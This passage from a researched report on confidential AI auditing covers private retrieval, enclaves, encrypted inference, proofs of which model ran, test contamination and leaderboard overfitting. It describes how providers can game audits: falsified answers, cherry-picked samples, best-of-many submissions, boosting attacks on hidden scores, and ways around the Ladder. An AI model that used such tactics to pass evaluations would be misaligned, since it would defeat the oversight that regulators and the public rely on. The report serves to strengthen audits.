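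Five canaries are still few. An auditor drawing them at random from all of C would need about 88 to catch those 84 false answers 95% of the time, and about 750, more than the entire audit set, if the provider falsified only 10. An auditor who already knows a lot about the true answers can look for manipulation in other ways, but also depends on the provider not knowing exactly what the auditor expects.

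### Whether the auditor learns only the labels in S

Godinot and colleagues write that the auditor learns only the model's answers on S. A provider would care about this because labels on a large set could help someone copy the model. But ordinary PIR protects only the client's choice, not the rest of the server's data. Symmetric PIR protects both, but VeriSimplePIR as published is not symmetric. De Castro and Lee say their setting doesn't require hiding the database from the client. One of their main examples is a list of leaked passwords, which needs no protection from the people who search it.

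Each retrieval gives the auditor a whole column of the grid. In Godinot and colleagues' 128 KiB test, a query takes 384 bytes and a response about 8,000. If each number takes 64 bits, as in de Castro and Lee's benchmarks, these sizes imply a grid of 48 columns and 1,000 rows. An auditor making 400 random retrievals would have about a 99% chance of receiving every column, and therefore all of the roughly one million labels. In the 8 GiB test, the grid has about 14,000 columns, so 400 retrievals would expose at most about 3% of the database.

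The digest also reveals information about the labels, although Godinot and colleagues say that the auditor cannot learn them from it. It contains no secret randomness, so anyone can at least check a guess against it. In the small example, 539 can only be 137 + 402, which reveals all three answers. A real digest contains many such sums for each row of the grid, about a thousand in de Castro and Lee's SimplePIR benchmarks. When a row has only 48 entries, the auditor has far more equations than unknowns and can find every label with ordinary algebra before retrieving anything.

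None of this helps the provider cheat, but it weakens the case for using PIR in a small audit. The 2,000 labels in the worked case would fit into 250 bytes, much less than a single retrieval exchanges, so the provider could send them all. The canaries would remain secret, and the auditor could compute the gap on C exactly. But because there would be no sampling error, the provider would then need only 10 false answers to be certain of passing if no canary caught it. The auditor could make up for that by lowering the tolerance by 0.074, which would bring the number of false answers needed back to 84.

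PIR makes more sense when the provider has a good reason to withhold most of its answers, but then the protocol needs the extra protection that VeriSimplePIR lacks. PIR would also be more useful if the auditor kept its criterion secret along with its selection. If the provider didn't know whether the auditor would compare applicants by sex, age or region, it would have to make the gaps between groups look small on all three. Godinot and colleagues prefer a plain random sample, partly because a provider might suspect the auditor of tailoring any other selection to produce a particular result.

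In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) limit what the auditor learns but do not hide its queries. The auditor has its own pool of unlabelled cases and chooses each query based on earlier answers. It learns how the model treats members of different groups relative to one another, and does not try to reconstruct the model. Ajarra and Basu show that choosing a limited set of these comparisons that would identify the model is computationally hard in the worst case. In their setting, the provider may start falsifying answers once the auditor's running estimate looks bad. The robust version of their method needs more queries but tolerates this as long as the chance of corrupting each comparison stays below one half, a limit that a provider controlling every answer could exceed.

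### Who chooses the candidate set

An unrepresentative C can make the result misleading even if the auditor hides S perfectly. In R²esPIR, either side can propose C, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.

A provider that proposes C can choose cases on which its model looks fair. It then doesn't need to falsify anything, so no canary will catch it. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study how to build such a sample. They measure fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the group with the lower rate divided by that of the group with the higher rate. A common rule requires a ratio of at least 0.8. One of their methods gives every case a weight and finds the smallest overall change in the weights that raises the ratio to the required minimum. The provider then samples according to those weights.

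Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 38% of women, a ratio of 0.76. A small change to the sample, giving rates of 49% and 39.2%, would raise the ratio to 0.8. The lender would include approved women about 3% more often than it should and refused women about 2% less often, with similar small changes for men. If C contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women from a pool five times as large, both rates differ from the true ones by less than one standard error, and a statistical test of the approval rates would probably not detect the change. With 10,000 of each from a pool of 100,000, the same changes in the rates would be at least two standard errors in each group, and a test that combined the two groups would normally detect them.

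Lafargue and colleagues propose that a supervisory authority compare the submitted sample with the full dataset. The authority can draw many random samples of the same size and measure how far each is from the full data. If the submitted sample is further than 95% of them, the authority has reason to suspect manipulation. Lafargue and colleagues try several distance measures because a provider that knows which one the authority uses can build a sample to pass the check. The check requires access to the provider's full data, and an authority with that access could draw C itself.

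An auditor who proposes C without that access can be unfair to an honest provider. In *P2NIA* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They measured the gap between men and women using data from each of the other states. The true gap was 0.01, but the estimates were wrong by about 0.13 on average. With data from six states, including Nebraska and Utah, the auditor would have wrongly concluded that the gap exceeded a limit of 0.2. A larger sample from the wrong state would not correct this error.

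Their remedy is to have the provider build the pool. The auditor says how many records it wants and which groups it will compare. The provider runs the model on its own data, protects the people in it by adding noise or generating artificial records, and sends the result with the model's answers. In their tests, this was much more accurate than an ordinary black-box audit. However, the black-box auditor in those tests knew only the possible values of each attribute and picked among them uniformly, which few competent auditors would do. Most of the reported results also use a weak privacy setting, at which the simplest of their methods would change a yes-or-no entry only about once in 22,000 times.

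The scheme also assumes the provider is honest. It does not prevent a provider from submitting a sample of the kind Lafargue and colleagues describe, or from making up the answers. Canaries would be hard to use, because an artificial applicant has never received a real decision.

It might be safer for the auditor to draw C at random from the provider's complete records for a fixed period. The provider could then distort C only by altering or omitting records. If the auditor had decision letters from a few hundred applicants, it could check whether all their cases appeared in the records before using any as canaries.

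## Running the model on queries the provider cannot read

Although private retrieval hides which answers an auditor uses, the provider still reads every question in the candidate set. That may be acceptable for loan applications, but not for expensive, unpublished prompts that the auditor wants to reuse. The auditor has to run the model on those prompts without showing them to the provider, which takes more work than private retrieval.

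The provider also has to protect the model's weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on outside access has concentrated on providers' security and neglected evaluators' privacy. Without that privacy, an evaluator's independence and results are hard to trust.

### Who runs the test

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes five arrangements for testing a model on a private set of questions and presents an open-source platform that supports all of them.

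| Arrangement | Who can read the queries | Who can read the weights | Whom or what the parties trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's ordinary interface | Auditor and provider | Provider | The provider, not to train on the queries |
| The auditor runs an open-weight model | Auditor | Everyone | The auditor, to run the test correctly |
| A third party runs the test | Auditor and third party | Provider and third party | The third party, to protect both |
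| Secure enclave | Auditor | Provider | The hardware and the software inside it |
| Secure multi-party computation | Auditor | Provider | The cryptography, and both sides following the protocol |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying the third arrangement. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, companies can submit models to a separate testing environment, where NIST runs them on hidden datasets supplied by other organizations. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

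Owners of the leading proprietary models seldom share their weights, even with a trusted body. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received such weights in readable form to keep a benchmark private. The enclave and multi-party computation are attempts to avoid needing a trusted body. NIST is working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

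### How an enclave identifies itself

A secure enclave has to hide data from the machine's operator and show outsiders which software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe how current chips do both.

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who copies the memory should get only encrypted data. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.

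The prompts are still readable inside the enclave, because the model has to compute on them. If the software there allows remote logins, an administrator could change the code, and a hostile program could send the prompts out. The enclave therefore needs an operating system that disables remote login, keyboard and screen, and restricts where programs can send data. The auditor also needs evidence that the enclave is running this software.

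That evidence comes from measuring each layer of software before it starts. The firmware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the operating system before handing over control, and the operating system does the same for the next layer. One common way to combine the fingerprints is

new value = hash(old value, next layer)

A toy version of the hash multiplies the old value by 7, adds a number that stands for the next layer, and keeps the last three digits. If the layers are 215, 48 and 630, the value goes from 215 to 553 to 501. Changing the middle layer from 48 to 49 changes the final value to 508. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different set of layers that produces the same final value.

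The attestation is a report containing these measurements, signed by the chip. The report includes a random number that the auditor just supplied, so the operator can't reuse an old report. It also includes a public key that the enclave created at startup. The auditor encrypts the prompts with that key, so an operator who passes along a genuine report still can't read them.

A measurement shows that the software is fixed, but not what it does. To let others check what it does, the developer publishes source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare fingerprints. An auditor without the skills to do this can rely on someone else's rebuild, and a single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

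The auditor sends the prompts only after checking the signature, the random number and every measurement. The provider makes the same checks before sending the weights. Neither can rebuild the chip's firmware, because its source is secret, so both have to trust Intel or AMD for that layer. They can still reject outdated versions, because the report includes the firmware version the chip is running.

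### Secret code on both sides

These checks protect a customer from a cloud company, but an audit has to protect two customers of the same machine from each other. This is fairly easy if both can read all the code. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer could inspect a short program that compares two numbers, confirm that the enclave is running it, and each send in a bank balance.

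In an audit, the provider's code for running the model and the auditor's code for grading the answers may both contain trade secrets. Neither party wants to approve a program it can't read, since that program could copy the auditor's prompts or the provider's weights.

Trask and colleagues propose blacking out only the sensitive parts of the code. Those parts may use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, and none that can send data over a network. OpenMined's syft-restrict tool checks the operations when a party submits its code. An auditor can then approve code without knowing exactly what it calculates, as long as every operation in it is harmless on its own.

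The list of permitted operations has to be stricter for the auditor's hidden code. Even without network access, the code could copy the weights into the results, which the enclave delivers to the auditor. The list therefore has to exclude operations that would leak the provider's property as well as those that reach the network.

An allow-list blocks the direct routes out of the enclave but not every indirect one. For example, hidden code could run slightly longer whenever a prompt mentions explosives, and a host watching the machine could measure the difference. Fixed response times would reduce this risk but make responses somewhat slower.

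With OpenMined's PySyft software, the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a test, and one of them rents the enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it.
3. Each party can supply a fake model or dataset with the same format as the real one, so that the other can write code to fit it.
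4. Each party uploads its real model or prompts, together with its code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, including the check on any blacked-out parts.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

The fake copies let an auditor write its own tests instead of choosing from a fixed set. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* compares this with an ordinary interface, whose owner must build a new function for each new kind of question.

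The provider may also worry that a secret test is a bad one. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the owner of the questions commit to the whole set before the test. An independent checker then picks 100 items at random, and the owner reveals them. If fewer than 95% of the items were sound, the chance of finding no bad ones would be below

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

An enclave can compare the questions it receives with the commitment, so the owner can't show the checker a good set and run a different one. The drawback is that the checker reads 100 of the questions.

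### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google and its partners announced the Gemini pilot mentioned earlier, the first evaluation of this kind to use a proprietary model and confidential prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family when it became generally available in July 2025.

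The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor, carried out the first test. It used prompts from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Outside suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms, so keeping the prompts secret also depends on those suppliers.

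The test ran on a rented machine in Google's cloud, with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor in its protected mode and an Intel processor that encrypts memory. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts before sending them, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff grade them. Keeping the answers from Google matters because an answer often reveals the question. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

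Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test on the same model, using private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The technical report gives no further details of that test.

The report doesn't give scores for either test or the number of prompts. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilot shows that two organizations with real secrets were willing to run a test this way, but the public learned nothing about how safe the model is.

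AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from companies that develop the most advanced models, although several of them, including Google DeepMind, let it use their models for free.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report, which all three authors co-signed, lists gaps that make this claim less certain.

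The most serious gap was in the code that ran the model. Google decided that rewriting it to use only open-source components would be too much work for the pilot, so it kept some proprietary operations. AVERI knew it could not inspect or allow-list all of the code and accepted this. As a result, the prompts were not fully protected against being copied by hidden code in the one place where they had to be readable.

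Outsiders also can't fully rebuild the operating system. Google publishes its source code and the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody without them can produce an identical file. AVERI could confirm that the measurement matched the one Google published, but could not independently verify that it came from the published source code.

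Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, whereas in the full design each party checks the chip maker's signature itself, without relying on a central service.

Because Google owned the model, the cloud, the operating system and the verification service, it might have been able to read the prompts without Intel's or Nvidia's help. The other partners also had some ties to Google. Andrew Trask, the report's lead author, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations, and OpenMined thanks Google for early funding and support.

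Nothing suggests that Google read the prompts. The arrangement was also better than sending them through the ordinary interface with a promise not to log them, because prompts that never reach a company's normal servers are much less likely to end up in its training data by accident. An auditor worried about deliberate copying would need the three gaps closed, and would be wise to insist on a host other than the provider.

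### The trial with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a smaller trial in 2024 that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute on a different host, Microsoft's cloud. The trial used an H100 with an AMD processor. Services run by Nvidia and Microsoft checked the attestation, so the model's supplier did not control that step.

Neither side used any real secrets. GPT-2, a public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The researchers could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

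The test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds from drafting the code to receiving the result, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and agreeing on what to run took the rest. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

Running the model in protected mode adds little computing overhead. The Gemini report puts it below 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia, not from the pilot. Rajore and colleagues measured that on an H100, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 1% longer per question in protected mode, and BERT, a much smaller language model, took 18% longer.

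The Gemini pilot used one processor, but the largest current models need many. The connections between processors must also be encrypted, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between them could reveal proprietary information. Auditing a leading model would require a protected cluster of processors, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

### Attacks through the memory

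Recent attacks show that Trask and colleagues make too strong a claim when they write that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. Their reason is that the keys never leave the chip.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used less than $1,000 of parts to build a device that sits between a server's memory module and its motherboard, and recorded the encrypted traffic. For speed, the processors they attacked always encrypt a given value at a given memory address the same way. An observer can therefore tell when a value recurs, and can work out the secret signing key bit by bit by watching the traffic while the chip's software makes signatures.

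The team recovered attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. The auditor would find the signature and measurements valid and send its prompts to an ordinary computer. The team also showed that stolen keys can undermine the attestation of Nvidia's protected graphics processors. The Gemini pilot combined Intel's memory encryption with one of these processors.

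*Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, describes a roughly $50 device that works on an older type of memory. The device behaves normally while the machine starts, then silently redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, which breaks Intel and AMD protections.

Intel and AMD say their designs do not aim to stop someone who can physically tamper with the machine. This limit is reasonable for most cloud customers, since a stranger can't easily walk into a data centre. But if the provider being audited owns the data centre, as Google did, it can get to the machine. A signed report does not show the auditor where the machine is or who has had access to it.

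Some attacks don't need physical access. *StackWarp* (2026) showed that a malicious host could take control of software inside AMD's protected machines by manipulating how the processor tracks its working memory. AMD has issued updates, so an auditor can guard against this attack by rejecting reports from machines that lack them. Changing how a chip encrypts its memory is much harder than issuing such updates.

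The obvious precaution is to have a neutral host house the machines, with contracts and inspections covering who can touch them. That helps the auditor but exposes the provider, whose weights would sit in a building it doesn't control. Because of the attacks, both sides depend on the host more than enclaves were originally meant to require.

### Arithmetic on encrypted queries

With homomorphic encryption, the auditor encrypts the query, the provider runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and only the auditor can decrypt the answer. The provider never has the query in readable form, even inside a chip, and the weights never leave the provider.

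Much of a neural network consists of the same multiplying and adding that the provider did in the earlier retrieval example. If a query contains the numbers 4 and 5, and the model's weights are 3 and 2, the provider can compute

3 × enc(4) + 2 × enc(5) = enc(22)

without learning any of the auditor's numbers.

Between these sums, however, a network applies non-linear functions. One of the simplest, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To apply it directly, the provider would have to know whether an encrypted number is positive. The encryption schemes that researchers mostly use for language models offer only addition and multiplication, so the provider has to use an approximation. Between −1 and 1, for instance,

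0.0625 + 0.5x + 0.5x²

is never more than 0.0625 away from ReLU. At x = 4, though, it gives about 10 instead of 4. A longer formula can be accurate over a wider range, but requires more multiplications.

Those multiplications are the expensive part. The encryption relies on small random errors, which grow each time the provider multiplies two encrypted numbers. Before the errors swamp the result, the provider has to refresh the numbers with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Language models also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions:

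e^(score) / (sum of e^(score) over the whole list)

This needs exponentials and a division, and the provider has to approximate both in every layer of the model.

### Splitting the numbers between two computers

Secure multi-party computation avoids some of this work by having the auditor and provider compute together. They split each secret number into two shares that look random. For example, if they keep only the last two digits of every sum, the auditor can split 7 into 52 and 55, which add up to 107, or 07. The auditor keeps one share and sends the other to the provider. Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret number.

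To add two secret numbers, each side just adds its own shares. Multiplication takes some preparation. Suppose the auditor's query contains x = 7 and the provider's model contains a weight w = 3. Beforehand, the two sides obtain shares of two random numbers and their product, say a = 5, b = 9 and c = 45, without either side knowing these values. They then reveal two differences, x − a = 2 and w − b = −6. Since a and b are random, the differences say nothing about x or w. The product is

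x × w = c + (x − a) × b + (w − b) × a + (x − a) × (w − b)

or 45 + 18 − 30 − 12 = 21. Each side can compute its share of this total from its shares of a, b and c.

Non-linear functions take extra work here too, but for a different reason. Whether a number is positive depends on how its two shares combine, digit by digit, so the computers have to exchange many more messages to determine this.

Both sides learn the model's architecture, but the weights stay secret. Rajore and colleagues also note that the fastest systems assume both sides follow the instructions, which is hard to justify when the audit exists because the provider might cheat. Other versions don't need this assumption but are generally slower.

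### How long an encrypted answer takes

Rajore and colleagues timed three language models on ordinary hardware, in an enclave, and with EzPC, a multi-party computation system, on two machines with one H100 each. The last column gives their total time for each test divided by the number of questions.

| Model | Ordinary machine | Enclave | EzPC | Data exchanged per question with EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
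| BERT-base | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata (Hindi) | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 15 GB |
| Llama2-7B | 0.053 s | 0.054 s | 12.3 s | 39 GB |

EzPC ran Llama about 230 times slower than an ordinary machine. At that speed, over the 24-gigabit connection used in the test, an audit of 400 questions would take 82 minutes, which an auditor could easily accept. On a 1-gigabit connection between two organizations, moving the 39 GB for each question would take two and a half to five minutes, depending on how evenly the traffic divides between the two directions. Llama also had to produce only the last word of a passage in the test, so these times are a poor guide to how long longer answers would take.

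Homomorphic encryption sends far less data but takes longer to compute. *THOR* (2025), by Moon, Yoo and colleagues, reports that BERT-base took 10.4 minutes to process 128 tokens on one graphics processor. *Cachemir* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took just under 100 seconds to generate each token.

An auditor who wants 400 answers of 200 tokens each needs 80,000 tokens. At 100 seconds per token, that would take about 93 days on one processor, or about a day on 93 processors. A yes-or-no audit, with one token per answer, would take about 11 hours on one processor, plus the time to process the questions. Encrypted computation is becoming feasible for small models that approve loans or sort job applications, but it remains impractical for long conversations with the largest chatbots.

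### Proving which model ran

Encryption hides the query but doesn't show what the provider did with it. The provider could run a smaller or more cautious model, or encrypt a stock refusal without running a model, and the decrypted answer would still look normal to the auditor.

Verifiable computation addresses this problem. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. With each answer, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that input. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

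A proof can be much quicker to check than the computation is to repeat. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, W and X, gives a third table, Y. Instead of redoing the multiplication, a checker can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

W × (X × r) = Y × r

This replaces one slow multiplication of two matrices with three quick multiplications of a matrix by a vector. A false Y will almost always fail the check if the checker draws r from a large enough range. Proof systems for neural networks use related random checks, adapted so that the checker never sees W. For non-linear functions, the provider can prove that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table of correct values.

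Producing the proof is the slow part. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 400 runs would take about 100 hours. *zkGPT* (2025), by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved a run of GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds.

A proof also has to cover the randomness in a language model's answers. If a chatbot gives prohibited advice 30% of the time, the provider could run the committed model five times on an audit query and submit the best answer with a valid proof. All five answers would contain prohibited advice only 0.24% of the time. To prevent this, the auditor can supply the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words, and require the proof to include them.

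In both systems, the party that makes the proof can read the query. To keep the query hidden, the provider would have to prove that it carried out the encrypted computation correctly, which adds time to a computation that is already slow. An enclave can hide the query and identify the software while adding a few percent to the computing time, so auditors have tried enclaves first despite the attacks.

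The provider loads the weights after the enclave starts, so the enclave's report covers them only if the enclave's software also measures them. Even then, the auditor needs separate evidence that customers get the same model. Running customers' queries in enclaves too could help provide it, and would also keep encrypted queries from revealing that their sender is an auditor. The approach also has uses outside audits. Google's Private AI Compute service processes users' data with language models in protected hardware.

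## Keeping a query set secret over repeated audits

An enclave or an encrypted protocol protects a set of questions during one audit. Auditors who want to compare results from year to year have to reuse at least some of the questions, and each use is another chance for them to leak. If every audit carried an independent 5% chance of leaking the set, the chance of at least one leak over ten audits would be about 40%. It therefore makes sense to plan how often to reuse the questions.

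### What stays behind after an audit

A provider can keep questions sent through its ordinary interface in its logs, and staff may read some of them, for instance after a safety filter flags a conversation. Rajore and colleagues point out that a provider can find it hard to identify test questions even if it wants to keep them out of its training data. They cite a survey of research papers, which estimated how much test material had reached GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have leaked data by using a form of access that didn't rule out training on it. The survey put the total at 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them.

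An auditor can ask the provider for a zero-retention agreement, a contract under which the provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle tests of abstract reasoning, requires one from every provider it tests. As a result, some models go untested. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on condition that it could keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, ARC Prize declined to run its private questions on the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Some other evaluators also withheld their prompts.

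Anthropic deletes the data after the 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. The investigation exception matters for safety audits because a batch of questions about weapons might prompt an investigation. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the retention requirement for those versions, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists versions 5 to 5.2 as subject to it unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exception. An auditor would want written confirmation of the rule for the exact model.

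Even a firm agreement may not prevent an accidental leak, which is one reason to use an enclave.

### How much a leaked set inflates the score

Xu and colleagues found benchmark leaks in about half the models they tested in 2024. According to Trask and colleagues, these leaks affected both the initial training and later stages. To measure how a leak affects a score, researchers need models whose exposure they control.

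In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and number of copies, from none to 3,162.

With up to 10 copies of the test in their training data, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect.

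MATH contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's. A few hundred audit questions that leaked once into the trillions of tokens used to train a leading model would be a far smaller share. The same questions could matter much more if they leaked into the smaller datasets that developers later use to refine a model's behaviour, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not test this.

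A single copy of MATH in the training data did change the models' token probabilities. Almost all the models trained on one copy assigned its reference solutions a higher probability than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate any amount of training on clean data would produce. The estimate extrapolates from five small models to unlimited computing power, so the exact comparison is doubtful. Still, the result suggests that a leak can be detectable before it changes the score.

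When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models fell back to the level of the clean ones, because they had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. But the clean models solved almost none of the problems, at most 0.04% of the altered ones, and models that weak have little ability to build on what they memorise. A leading model might learn a general method from leaked questions, in which case rewording them would remove less of the advantage. The team also cautions against applying its thresholds to the largest models.

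### Picking the best of many versions

A provider can also gain from repeated testing without keeping any of the questions. It can submit several versions of a model, see their scores and publish only the best one, whose score is partly due to luck.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) document this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. From January to March 2025, the team collected random comparisons and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They found 27 private versions from Meta in March alone, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the whole period. The site let providers withhold scores they didn't like, and did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one customers could use.

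To measure the benefit, the team entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The margins of error were around 20 points either way, so the gap between the identical copies is consistent with chance. A provider exploits this chance variation by keeping the copy with the higher rating. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

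Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Their simulations don't help much, because one part of the paper gives the benefit as about 100 points for 10 versions and another gives it as about 50 points for 20. Many of the researchers also work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The same tactic would work against a regulator. Suppose a chatbot gives prohibited advice in response to 6% of risky requests, and the limit is 5%. In an audit of 400 requests, it has about a 23% chance of passing by luck. If the provider can submit ten equally bad versions, and their results vary independently, there is a 93% chance that at least one passes.

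Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many private versions each provider can have at a time, such as three. Before the audit begins, a regulator could also make the provider name the version it intends to deploy.

Private testing also gave providers more of the Arena's questions. By entering three versions instead of one, Singh and colleagues raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they replaced 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data. Its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A provider can therefore prepare for a style of question as well as particular questions, and new questions in the same style don't remove that advantage.

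### Learning the answers from the scores

With enough attempts, a provider can work out the hidden answers from its scores. Suppose a test has five yes-or-no questions. The provider submits random guesses, sees only the total score each time, and keeps three sets of guesses that scored above half.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (hidden) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
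| First guesses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Second guesses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Third guesses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Majority of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

Each set of guesses matches the correct answers slightly more than half the time, so a majority vote cancels some of the errors. The provider has learned nothing about the subject and would still get only half of any new questions right.

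Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe this as a boosting attack and show that the false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions. If the provider also uses guesses that scored below half, by reversing them, then after k submissions on n questions it can expect a score of about

Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated the attack on 1,000 questions. The score climbed from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions, which agrees with the formula. Ten submissions on a set of 400 would raise it only to about 0.55.

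Few audits would allow hundreds of attempts, and real developers respond to scores in milder ways than submitting random guesses. For example, they keep the training changes that raised their last score, and each such choice fits the model a little more closely to the hidden query set.

Encrypting the questions does not stop a provider from overfitting to them. The provider could submit programs that each turn any text into an arbitrary but repeatable yes or no, and then combine the ones that scored well. It would need only the scores to do this, so it would never have to read a question.

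### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt limit this kind of leakage by releasing less information. Their method, the Ladder, gives a provider a new score only if it beats the last released one by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the provider sees its old score again. With a margin of 0.05, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Released score |
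|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.712 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.748 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.781 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.766 | 0.80 |

Under the Ladder, the provider learns only that neither its second nor its third version scored above 0.75. Exact scores would have shown it that both were slight improvements worth building on. Because the Ladder hides small lucky gains, the provider can't combine them.

With ordinary scoring, the error in the best published score can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin the Ladder's error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

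(log(k × n) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so a thousand times as many would make little difference. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, ordinary scoring inflated the result badly, while the Ladder inflated it only slightly. Blum and Hardt also applied their method to 1,785 submissions from a real contest, and the ranking barely changed.

The guarantee is weak for small sets. Zheng's rule of thumb is that a precision of 0.1 takes about 1,000 questions and 0.01 takes about a million. A set of 400 questions would therefore give a precision of about 0.14, which is far too coarse to show whether a lender exceeds a limit by 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and a provider that submits twice a year poses much less of a threat.

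Zheng also found two ways around the Ladder. A participant with many accounts can use a new one for each submission and see every score. In an audit, subsidiaries or renamed products could serve as the extra accounts. The second way works against the version Blum and Hardt used in their experiments, which sets its own margin. That margin shrinks when two submissions are nearly identical, so a participant can get past it by changing two answers at a time.

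The Ladder never releases a score lower than a participant's previous best. That suits a contest, which only needs each participant's best result, but an auditor also has to report when a system gets worse. The auditor could instead keep the exact scores private and publish only whether the system passed. This would reveal very little about the questions, but it would also leave the public with very little information and wouldn't help the provider find the fault.

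### Tiers, reserves and new questions

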